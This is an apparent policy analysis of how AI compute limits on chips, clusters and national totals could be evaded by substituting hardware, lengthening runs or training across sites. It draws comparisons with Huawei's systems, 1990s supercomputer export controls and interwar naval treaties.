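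Substituting H20s for H100s would help inference more than pre-training. A model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill, like pre-training, usually depends on arithmetic speed, so the H20 fleet would do no better than the H100s. Decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so the H20s could produce up to eight times as much when each chip serves only a few users. A ceiling on speed alone would therefore hold pre-training to roughly the intended scale but leave room for inference to grow severalfold.

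### Adding memory and power

Now add a ceiling on memory at the H100 fleet's 80 million gigabytes, and then one on power at its 700 megawatts. If the country buys only one kind of chip, the number it may hold is the smallest that any of the ceilings allows:

N = min(T₁/x₁, T₂/x₂, …),

where Tₖ is the national ceiling on property k and xₖ is the amount of it in one chip. The memory ceiling allows 80 million ÷ 96, or about 833,000 H20s. The power ceiling alone would allow 1.75 million, so adding it to the other two changes nothing.

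| Ceilings in force | H20s permitted | Speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6.69 million | 100% | 803% | 799% | 382% |
| Speed and memory | 833,000 | 12% | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Speed, memory and power | 833,000 | 12% | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Speed and power | 1.75 million | 26% | 210% | 209% | 100% |

The percentages compare each H20 fleet with a million H100s. When speed and memory are both capped, the H20 loses most of its appeal. A million H100s already reach both caps, so adding one H20 means removing 1.2 H100s to free enough memory. Each swap loses about 1,040 trillion operations per second and leaves bandwidth almost unchanged, but it saves 440 watts, so a country short of electricity might still make it.

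The memory ceiling works only if it also covers the memory that AI chips can use in place of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Qualcomm's AI200, an inference card with 768 gigabytes of LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower than HBM. A ceiling on all memory attached to AI chips would allow at most 104,000 of these cards, while a ceiling on HBM alone would not count their memory. The wider ceiling would also cover the memory on gaming cards, so drafters would need to set a minimum size or speed to exclude ordinary computers.

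### The same caps on each chip and each cluster

If the caps apply to each chip, they become 990 trillion operations per second, 80 gigabytes of memory and 700 watts. The H20 would be unlawful because its memory is 16 gigabytes over the cap, although a maker could comply by selling it with 80. Even ten million H100s would be lawful. The national ceilings, by contrast, would allow up to 833,000 H20s but limit H100s to one million.

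The same method gives fewer caps for a cluster. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues now covers any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes. Rahman proposed the memory test because a developer who trains across many unregistered clusters benefits from chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100s have about the speed of 16 H100s but 4,000 gigabytes of memory.

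The added test cuts the largest unmonitored cluster of H20s from 107 chips to 13. Those 13 have about as much memory and bandwidth as 16 H100s, but the arithmetic speed of only two. Rahman expects little burden on ordinary users, since research workstations and standard eight-chip servers stay well below 1,280 gigabytes. However, a million H100s would still pass a test of size alone if their owner kept them in 62,500 separate groups of 16.

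### Five substitutions at three levels

The table assumes that each limit caps speed, memory and power together, and that authorities can enforce it.

| Substitution | Limit on each chip | Limit on each cluster | National ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number for quality | Open: an owner may buy any number of permitted chips. | Partly open: extra chips use up a cluster's allowance, but the owner may start another cluster. | Closed for capped properties: seven H20s use more of the speed ceiling than one H100. |
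| Memory for speed | Closed within a chip, but every extra chip brings more memory. | Closed within a cluster: the memory cap cuts 107 H20s to 13. | Closed: the memory ceiling cuts 6.69 million H20s to 833,000. |
| Long-distance links for local ones | Open, but rarely useful, because the owner may connect all the chips at one site. | Open where authorities cannot tell that separate clusters are working together. | Open, but it gains nothing, because chips count towards the total wherever in the country they are. |
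| Longer running time for higher speed | Open, although buying more chips is usually quicker. | Open: 16 H100s can finish in years what a large cluster does in hours. | Open: the ceiling covers the hardware and not the hours it runs. |
| Foreign capacity for domestic | Open if another country allows better chips and rents them out. | Open if another country allows larger clusters and rents them out. | Open if the total counts chips by location, and closed if it also counts what domestic users rent abroad. |

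If the rule caps only speed, the entries for memory change to "open" at every level. Time stays open at every level, whichever hardware properties the rule caps.

### Specialised chips under a summed limit

A national ceiling limits the total across all chips, so a country can hold some chips far above the average if others are far below it. This suits operators who process prompts (prefill) and generate answers (decode) on different chips. In *HBM Is Not All You Need*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an A100 left about 97 per cent of its memory bandwidth idle while processing 4,000-token prompts. They then built a system in which four Tenstorrent chips with cheap graphics memory process the prompts and one A100 generates the answers. It delivered up to 4.8 times as much output per dollar as conventional systems, counting only requests answered within set time limits.

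Those cost savings do not extend to every capped property. With a 32-billion-weight model, the mixed system handled 1.85 times as many requests as two A100s but had about 2.6 times their total processing performance (TPP), so the A100s would have been the better choice under a TPP ceiling. The mixed system had only half as much HBM, so it would have been the better choice under an HBM ceiling.

Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *SPAD*, designed a chip for each phase and simulated both.

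| Property | Prefill Chip | Decode Chip | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second, trillions | 1,920 | 540 | 990 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 64 | 80 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 2.05 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Maximum power, watts | 596 | 507 | 700 |

A chip limit at the H100's specifications would forbid the Prefill Chip, which is almost twice as fast, but the national ceilings would allow a mix of Prefill Chips and Decode Chips. Zhang and colleagues found that, for chatbot conversations, 64 Prefill Chips and 136 Decode Chips could replace 184 H100s. At that ratio, the speed ceiling would allow about 323,000 Prefill Chips and 686,000 Decode Chips. Together they would stay within the memory and power ceilings and do 93 per cent of the work of a million H100s on 77 per cent of the power.

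Writing code involves longer prompts and shorter answers, so the best mix for it has more Prefill Chips. At the speed ceiling, that mix would do only 65 per cent of the H100s' work. Zhang and colleagues were trying to reduce cost. A designer working under a national ceiling would make different choices, because each property would use up some of the allowance as well as money.

Chip makers have begun to sell hardware of this kind. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, described two versions of one chip that Huawei planned for 2026, the Ascend 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. Both use the same die and have the same TPP, about 8,000, so a speed ceiling applies equally to both. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, the 950PR has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and the 950DT has 4.0. A per-chip bandwidth cap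 at the H100's level would forbid the 950DT, while a national bandwidth ceiling would allow it as long as enough other chips had less.

Nvidia also announced a prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, which *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) described as "skinny on memory bandwidth and relatively fat on compute". The company has since dropped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026), and now sells a chip for decode instead. In the Groq 3 LPX system, in full production since August 2026, Nvidia's Rubin chips process the prompt and the LPX chips speed up the answer. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* describes two ways to divide the work: the Rubin chips either handle the whole prompt and then pass their working record to the LPX chips, or keep the record and share the work on every token with the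 LPX chips.

Each LPX chip has only half a gigabyte of SRAM, fast memory on the chip itself, but NVIDIA puts that memory's bandwidth at 150 terabytes per second, about 45 times the H100's. A full rack has 256 chips, with 128 gigabytes of SRAM and 40,000 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* puts the rack's speed at about 315 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. If that figure counts dense arithmetic, the rack is about as fast as 159 H100s.

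The country in the example could give up 100,000 of its million H100s and use their share of the speed ceiling for about 630 LPX racks. The racks would have 7.5 times the memory bandwidth of the original million H100s. They would fit in the memory allowance freed by the 100,000 H100s, even counting the 12 terabytes of slower memory in each rack, and would stay within the power ceiling if each drew no more than about 110 kilowatts. This bandwidth applies only to data in the racks' SRAM, which could hold about 100 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per weight. A joint ceiling on speed, memory and power would still leave a very large gap for fast inference.

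A bandwidth ceiling at the H100 fleet's level would close the gap, cutting the 630 racks to eight if the other 900,000 H100s stayed. But the ceiling would have to count SRAM. The H200 rule's bandwidth limit covers only DRAM, and each LPX chip's TPP of about 9,800 is less than half the rule's TPP limit. Drafters who counted SRAM would also have to count the caches on ordinary chips, or specify which on-chip memory holds a model's weights.

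A cluster limit can block a specialised chip design that a national ceiling allows. About 25 LPX chips would use up a cluster allowance of 16 H100-equivalents, and together they would have 12.5 gigabytes of SRAM, too little for any large model.

### Longer runs instead of faster hardware

A developer with half the hardware can do the same arithmetic in twice the time. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, working at 40 per cent of rated speed, would take about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, a delay long enough to support the draft treaty's ban.

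A national ceiling has to be very low to have the same effect. The million H100s in the example could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 70 hours if they all worked on one run. With a ceiling of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the same run would take about 290 days, and a determined government could wait that long.

Developers normally avoid very long runs because a later start would let them use better methods. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model in T years, and methods improve by a factor of g each year. If the developer waits w years, fixes the method and then trains until the deadline, the effective computation is proportional to

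gʷ × (T − w),

which is greatest when the run lasts 1 ÷ ln g years. With the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, that is about 11 months. If leading chips also become 1.6 times faster each year and the developer can buy the same number of them, the best length falls to less than eight months.

A fixed ceiling on hardware removes the incentive to delay a run until hardware improves, and restrictions on research weaken the incentive to wait for better methods. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the best run would last about two and a half years. This simple calculation ignores developers who change methods partway through a run, but it suggests that a successful agreement would make long runs more worthwhile than they are today. Rahman assumes that runs last at most two years, which may be too short under such an agreement, although Rahman reports that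 the conclusions hold under other assumptions.

A cap on the total operations in a run closes this substitution, because a slow run uses as many operations as a fast one. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes four proposals with numerical thresholds, and one of them, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, relies on such a cap alone, banning runs above 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would then have the harder job of checking what the chips have been doing.

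Time is a weaker substitute for hardware when users are waiting for replies. It works well for inference that generates training data or reinforcement learning attempts, because nobody needs those results immediately.

### Inference in many small clusters

Inference is much easier to divide among clusters than pre-training is, if each cluster can hold a complete copy of the model. Each of the 62,500 clusters of 16 H100s could run Llama 3.1 405B and serve its own users.

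Dividing inference this way still makes it less efficient. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 810 of the 1,280 gigabytes in a small cluster, leaving 29 gigabytes per chip for the working records of users' text. If one copy served users from 128 H100s, each chip would have 74 gigabytes free, enough for about two and a half times as many records. At 8 bits per weight, the difference falls to a factor of 1.4. Scher and Thiergart estimate that efficient inference takes dozens to low hundreds of well-connected chips, so a limit of around 100 would reduce efficiency much less for most operators than a limit of 16.

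Very large models would not fit on a cluster of 16 H100s. A model of 6 trillion weights, Lucid Computing's estimate for Anthropic's Fable, needs 3,000 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. An operator would have to split it among at least three such clusters and pass data between them for every token. Under the draft treaty, those clusters would count as one because they would be working together. The memory cap therefore limits the size of the model an unmonitored cluster can run, as well as how useful the cluster is for training.

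Specialised chips also bring back some of the traffic between clusters. If prefill and decode run in different clusters, the prefill cluster has to send the working record of every prompt to the decode cluster. For a 32-billion-weight model and a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, Wei and colleagues put that record at 2 gigabytes, or 1 gigabyte in 8-bit form. The 8-bit version would take eight seconds to send over Lucid's proposed link of 125 megabytes per second, and about 17 minutes at the 1 megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed. Operators would have to put both kinds of chip in the same pod, and the mix they needed would be different for coding than for conversation.

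A Chinese company that wanted to serve a chatbot could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked data centres abroad, stay below the threshold in the US rule of November 2026, and lose little efficiency. To pre-train a model on all 7,000 chips, it would need linked sites, and their combined capacity would exceed the threshold. Of the three levels, only a national limit that counts rented chips would restrict how much inference the company could buy.

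## Whether many permitted chips can do the work of better ones

A buyer can replace a fast chip with several slow ones only if the slow ones work well together. Suppose the fast chip has a speed of S and achieves a share U of that speed in practice. The number of slower chips needed to match it is

N = (S ÷ s) × (U ÷ u),

where s is the speed of each slower chip and u is the share of that speed it achieves. The specifications give the first ratio. The second depends on the task, the links and the software, and it often exceeds one because chips in a larger group spend more time waiting for each other. Huawei has tried this substitution with AI chips. Governments had met it before, when they limited computers and warships one at a time.

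### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's because of restrictions on manufacturing, not because a rule caps their speed. The Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, far above the US export threshold of 4,800. But Huawei's engineers have the same problem as a company that is allowed to buy only slow chips.

Their solution is the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910Cs with fast links so that each chip can exchange data with any other. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 Blackwell chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares the two systems, and TechPowerUp lists the figures for single chips.

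| Property | One 910C | One Blackwell chip | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei system ÷ Nvidia system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second, trillions | 780 | 2,500 | 300,000 | 180,000 | 1.7 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 128 | 192 | 49,200 | 13,800 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.2 | 8 | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |
| System power, kilowatts | – | – | About 595 | About 145 | 4.1 |
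| Watts per trillion operations per second | – | – | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The power figures assume that the Nvidia system draws 145 kilowatts and apply Patel and colleagues' multiple of 4.1.

Each 910C is less than a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, but Huawei uses more than five times as many chips, so its system is faster overall. Sources differ slightly on the systems' relative speed and power use. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper by Huawei's engineers, rates the 910C at 752 trillion operations per second, which would make the system 1.6 times as fast as Nvidia's instead of 1.7. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the power per operation at 2.3 times Nvidia's instead of 2.5.

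The number format matters more than either disagreement. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* notes that the Nvidia system runs even faster in shorter formats, including 4-bit, so Huawei's lead can disappear for models that work well in those formats.

For inference, the substitution seems to work. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* reports that Huawei's system, running DeepSeek-R1, processed 4.45 prompt tokens and generated 1.29 answer tokens each second for every trillion operations per second of rated speed. Huawei says this is more efficient than Nvidia chips running SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. If so, u is at least as high as U for this task, and the buyer needs no more extra chips than the specifications imply. But Huawei ran the test itself, and dividing by rated speed leaves out the cost of the extra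 chips and electricity.

The evidence on training is mixed. In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 8,192 Ascend chips and 13.2 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold at which the EU requires safety evaluations. The chips were in ordinary eight-chip servers, so training at that scale did not require a CloudMatrix. But in August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

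Huawei's plans for 2026 relied even more on the number of chips. When Xu presented the Ascend 950 in September 2025, he also announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of 8,192 chips planned for the last quarter of 2026. Each chip has a TPP of about 8,000, lower than the 910C's. The system would have about 4,100 H100-equivalents, compared with about 300 for the CloudMatrix. All of that growth would come from using 21 times as many chips.

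### Electricity, optical links, failures and silicon

The CloudMatrix needs about two and a half times as much electricity as the Nvidia system to do the same amount of arithmetic. Patel and colleagues don't think this holds China back, because since about 2011 the country has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid.

The links are harder to build. Nvidia fits its 72 chips into one rack, so it can connect them with copper cables, which carry very fast signals only a short distance. The CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, 12 for the chips and four for the switches that connect them. Huawei therefore uses optical links, with 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip, to convert electrical signals into light and back. In 2022, Nvidia announced a 256-chip H100 system with a similar network but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, it was too expensive, used too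 much power and was unreliable.

Using more chips also means more failures. In large-scale pre-training, a single failed chip can stop the whole run until the operator restarts it from a saved copy. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. Matching that cluster's rated speed would take about 6,500 Blackwell chips or 20,800 Huawei 910Cs. If every chip caused interruptions as often as Meta's did, the Blackwell cluster would stop about every eight hours and the Huawei cluster about every two and a half hours. Good software can shorten each stop, and Patel and colleagues count software that prevents network failures among China's strengths.

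Chip production is the tightest constraint. The 910C and the Blackwell chip each contain two large dies, so a CloudMatrix uses 768 dies and the Nvidia system uses 144. Huawei needs 3.2 times as many dies for the same arithmetic speed. Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC had made 2.9 million dies for Huawei, enough for 800,000 of the older 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Together, the 910Cs would match the arithmetic speed of about 328,000 Blackwell chips.

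HBM was also scarce. Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, before the United States banned exports of HBM to China. Patel and colleagues describe how more kept arriving through a Taiwanese firm, which had HBM packaged with a cheap logic die and shipped the result legally. Chinese companies could unsolder the memory.

These estimates date from April 2025, and China's own factories have been expanding. CNAS forecasts that China will produce 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, which corresponds to about 495,000 910Cs, or 1,300 CloudMatrix systems. Running all of them would take about 770 megawatts, less than one large power station can supply, so China could power far more of these chips than it can make.

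### Scoring computers one at a time

From 1991 the United States controlled computer exports by a single score, composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to send a machine above a set score to countries such as China, India and Russia. The controls did not limit how many machines below that score a buyer could collect.

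The score did take account of processors linked inside one machine:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ.

TP is the theoretical performance of each processor, starting with the fastest, and C is the fraction of it that counts. For processors that shared memory, C was 0.75. If they had separate memories but fast, specially designed links, C started at 0.75 and fell in steps to 0.30 for every processor after the 256th. If an ordinary local network connected the processors, the regulations did not add their performance together.

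The combined score of a group of processors depended heavily on how they were connected. In 2000, a typical score for the fastest mass-market processors was 3,500 MTOPS. A thousand of them would have scored about 1.24 million MTOPS in one machine with fast, specially designed links, but only 3,500 if joined by Ethernet.

Some governments had been combining weak processors for decades. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, found that Soviet engineers hoped to make up for slow processors by using many of them. They tried a wide range of designs but rarely produced machines that met users' needs. The most powerful machine to reach series production, the Elbrus-2, had ten processors.

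India did better with imported parts. In 1986 it installed a Cray supercomputer under safeguards that kept most of its scientists from using it. Indian engineers were frustrated by such conditions and by high prices, so they built their own machine, the Param 8600, from 64 commercially available processors. They installed more than 30 Param systems, some of them in Canada, Germany and Russia. Writing and adapting the software remained a main concern, and one Indian centre employed over a hundred developers to do it.

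Goodman and colleagues concluded that nobody could control most clusters of workstations, since buyers could get the computers, networks and software anywhere. But they thought a cluster was less useful than a single machine with the same total speed, because its links were typically 10 to 100 times worse in capacity and delay. Clusters did well on problems that divide into independent pieces, such as analysing many images, but poorly on weather prediction, where processors must constantly exchange results. They therefore based their lowest workable threshold on the best widely sold multiprocessor machines rather than on clusters. They put it at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before 2000.

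According to Georgia Tech's catalogue, *Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995. A 1998 follow-up from the same Stanford centre (CISAC), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, still described hardware controls as viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

*Export Controls* (2000), from Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, was harsher. It called the controls ineffective because they applied to individual machines. The licence threshold for countries such as China and Russia had just risen to 28,000 MTOPS, but people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost.

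According to GAO, government scientists said that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. That was less of an obstacle in China and India, where skilled labour was cheap. Some problems could not be divided among processors at all, and GAO noted that a limit on single machines could still be effective for any of these that had military importance.

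Its experts suggested twelve ways to improve the system, several of which resemble current proposals for AI chips. One was to control the equipment that links computers, but manufacturers all over the world already made it. Another was to control the bandwidth between processor and memory, which would have singled out specialised supercomputers with sales of perhaps 300 a year. Most of the twelve suggestions did not address clusters.

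Meanwhile the government kept raising the threshold. For civilian buyers in countries such as China, it was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records that it rose from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002, which was 27 times the 1996 level.

In 2006 the United States replaced the score with adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. The result is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old score had treated cheap commodity systems as equal to specialised machines of greater military value. The Bureau set the new threshold at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, taking into account that China already had commodity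 clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

The new measure was not meant to limit clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives a Cray machine with 1,024 processors a score of about 1.6, more than twice the threshold. It gives an Ethernet cluster of four-processor servers, using processors of the same rated speed, a score of 0.006 however many servers the cluster contains. The guide treats InfiniBand, a fast network that many AI clusters now use, in the same way. It also gives a score of zero to any processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic, so the measure doesn't count the short-number arithmetic that AI depends on.

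According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), officials could not document how they had chosen the threshold of 0.75. At that threshold, 28 of 29 computers that they had licensed under strict conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence.

This history supports the objection to chip limits, but it is only a partial guide to AI. The processors in the 1990s clusters came from the huge market for personal computers and workstations, so buyers could get as many as they wanted. AI chips come from a few factories that cannot meet demand. But the slow links that held back the old clusters are less of an obstacle for Huawei, which designs its own fast links.

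### Cruisers between 1922 and 1930

Naval arms control involved a similar choice between limiting each ship and limiting the fleet. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped each country's total tonnage of battleships, but it limited cruisers only individually, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Most cruisers of the First World War had been much smaller. After the treaty, navies built cruisers up to the limit, much as Nvidia later designed the H20 to fit the US thresholds. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser totals.

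The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 finally set cruiser totals for three countries. France and Italy, which were building cruisers of the same type, did not accept the totals.

| Country | Cruisers with guns of about 8 inches laid down between the treaties | Number allowed in 1930 | Tonnage allowed for these cruisers | Tonnage allowed for cruisers with guns up to 6.1 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
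| Britain and its dominions | 15 | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 12 | 12 | 108,400 | 100,450 |
| United States | 10 | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 |

By the time negotiators agreed on totals, Britain and Japan had already started every large cruiser they would be allowed. The totals stopped both countries from building more and left the United States room to catch up, but they did not undo eight years of construction. A country that expects a ceiling on AI chips has the same reason to buy early.

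Designers then turned to the other category. Japan's Mogami class carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States and Britain responded with cruisers carrying fifteen and twelve 6-inch guns respectively. Many smaller guns replaced fewer large ones, on ships that could be almost as big. Japan had also designed the Mogamis so that it could later replace their gun turrets, and it gave them 8-inch guns after leaving the treaty system. A chip with a fast mode that the maker has switched off would pose the same problem for inspectors.

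The comparison with naval limits fails in several ways. Ten slow chips with good links can train the same model as three fast ones, but ten cruisers cannot combine into one battleship. Cruisers took years to build in shipyards that foreign observers could watch, and they stayed in service for about two decades, while chips leave factories by the hundred thousand, fit in a crate and are outdated within a few years. The naval limits also applied to the countries that built the ships, whereas the United States applies its chip rules to its customers.

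### Whether power, production or a total is the better second limit

Many permitted units can do the work of better ones when the work divides well, the buyer can get good enough links between them, and the units are plentiful. Inference usually meets these conditions more easily than pre-training, for which Huawei had to spend heavily to develop fast links and good software. Of the three, the supply of units has changed most since the 1990s, and it is also the one a second limit can affect most.

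A limit on electricity would reduce the substitution of weaker chips for better ones but would not stop it. By the figures above, a 100-megawatt site could run Nvidia systems with the combined speed of about 125,000 H100s, or CloudMatrix systems with that of about 51,000, so a buyer with weaker chips would still have about two-fifths of the computing. This disadvantage applies only if a treaty or a shortage caps electricity, and China has enough power stations and the means to build more. The disadvantage would also shrink if designers of permitted chips improved efficiency instead of speed.

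Production is currently the stronger restraint. Using 3.2 times as many dies and memory stacks for the same speed hurts a country that can't get enough of either. The US threshold for performance density relies on the same scarcity. But this restraint is temporary, because factories expand. It can also be evaded, as Huawei's purchases through shell companies and the unsoldered memory show. If China's factories began to produce advanced dies and HBM in very large numbers, a limit on each chip would restrain China little more than the old computer controls did.

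In that case, only a national limit would still be effective. It would have to cover weaker chips from the start, or buyers would switch to chips it didn't count, as navies switched to smaller guns. It would also have to be agreed before countries build stockpiles, since a limit agreed after years of buying may do little more than confirm what each side already owns.

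## Whether a cluster limit holds when training is spread over several sites

A developer could train one model across many clusters it owns, each of which complies with the limit. The draft treaty forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster. That rule looked easy to enforce when training needed so much traffic between chips that only data-centre links or dedicated fibre could carry it, but new training methods have removed most of that traffic.

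### How copies of a model can train apart

In ordinary pre-training, the copies of a model exchange corrections after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, for a model with 671 billion weights trained over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

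The copies can exchange corrections much less often. In the method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, published, every site starts from the same weights and trains on its own data for many steps. Each site then calculates how far its weights have moved. The sites average these movements, update the shared model and start again from the new weights. If they do this once every H steps,

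average traffic = data per exchange ÷ (H × time per step).

In one set of experiments, eight groups of chips matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the earlier example of Llama 3.1 405B, a 500-fold cut would reduce a pod's average traffic from 131 gigabytes per second to about 0.26. This is about 2.1 Gbit/s, less than a tenth of the 25 Gbit/s at which the draft treaty treats separate machines as one cluster.

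The saving makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them wastes some of what each has learned. Epoch AI cites later experiments in which going from one copy to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computation as a run at one site. A low cluster limit forces a large run into more pieces, so even a developer who is never caught would need more computation.

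### Decoupled DiLoCo and Covenant-72B

Google has continued this work to keep hardware failures from interrupting large training runs, not to avoid limits. If each chip fails once a year, a run on 1.2 million chips will have a failure about every 26 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which separate groups of chips train without waiting for one another, and a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. A group that fails can rejoin later.

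In simulations with 1.2 million chips, the system did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure and add chips back later. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. Models with up to 9 billion weights scored about as well as models trained in the ordinary way. The largest run for which the paper gives both model size and amount of data trained 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²² operations.

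*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In the paper's simulations of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, against 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training. The speeds used with this method are all below the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s, so the treaty's bandwidth test would not cover the connections. The treaty's other tests would still cover Google's sites, which are large enough to need registration.

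*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published training run over the internet, carried out with help from unvetted volunteers. At least 70 participants contributed to the run, about 17 of them to a typical update. They compressed their updates more than 146-fold. In each round they trained for 20 minutes and spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time.

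The finished model has 72.7 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens in ordinary data centres. It did worse on some other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning, where it scored 80.6 per cent and Llama 2 scored 84.3. The comparison shows that training over the internet can produce a good model of this size. It does not isolate the effect of the slow connections, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models were trained on different data.

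Each Covenant participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, roughly 20 H100-equivalents, so every participant would have had to register under the draft treaty. INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, is a better test of the treaty's limit because its participants had eight H100s each, half the unmonitored allowance. Together they performed about 6 × 10²² operations, six times the treaty's monitoring threshold, although the model was small, with 10 billion weights.

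Reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, is even easier to spread across sites. For INTELLECT-2, also described by Epoch AI, more than 800 machines helped train a model with 32 billion weights. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that updated the model.

### How far these runs are from the frontier

| Run | Connections between sites | Total operations | Compared with the treaty's ban at 10²⁴ |
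|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 0.06 times |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.48 times |
| Grok 4 | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times |
| Epoch AI's 23-site design | Dedicated fibre | 5 × 10²⁸ | 50,000 times |

The figure for Covenant-72B comes from Rahman. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, with about a thousand times the computation of Covenant-72B. It also finds that the computation in frontier runs grows about fivefold a year. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if growth has continued at that pace, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use close to 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is nearer ten thousand times the computation of Covenant-72B.

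A single large site also has far more computing power than the volunteers. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs each month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). At the usual estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, the site could do as much computation as the whole Covenant run in under an hour.

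Training runs over the internet have been growing about 20 times a year, compared with five times for frontier runs. In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but doubted that volunteers could find enough chips. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers for protein research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network backed by as much money as Bitcoin's $30 billion of equipment could reach 3 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI concluded that internet training was technically feasible at frontier scale but unlikely to catch up this decade.

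That forecast is reassuring about volunteers, but less so about a government that wants to break a treaty. A government could buy chips or divert them from its own industry instead of persuading strangers to lend them. It would also not need to reach the frontier, since the treaty bans runs at 10²⁴ operations and training Covenant-72B already took about half that many.

### Joining large sites with fibre

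Companies with enough money can build faster connections between sites rather than exchange data less often. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the sites.

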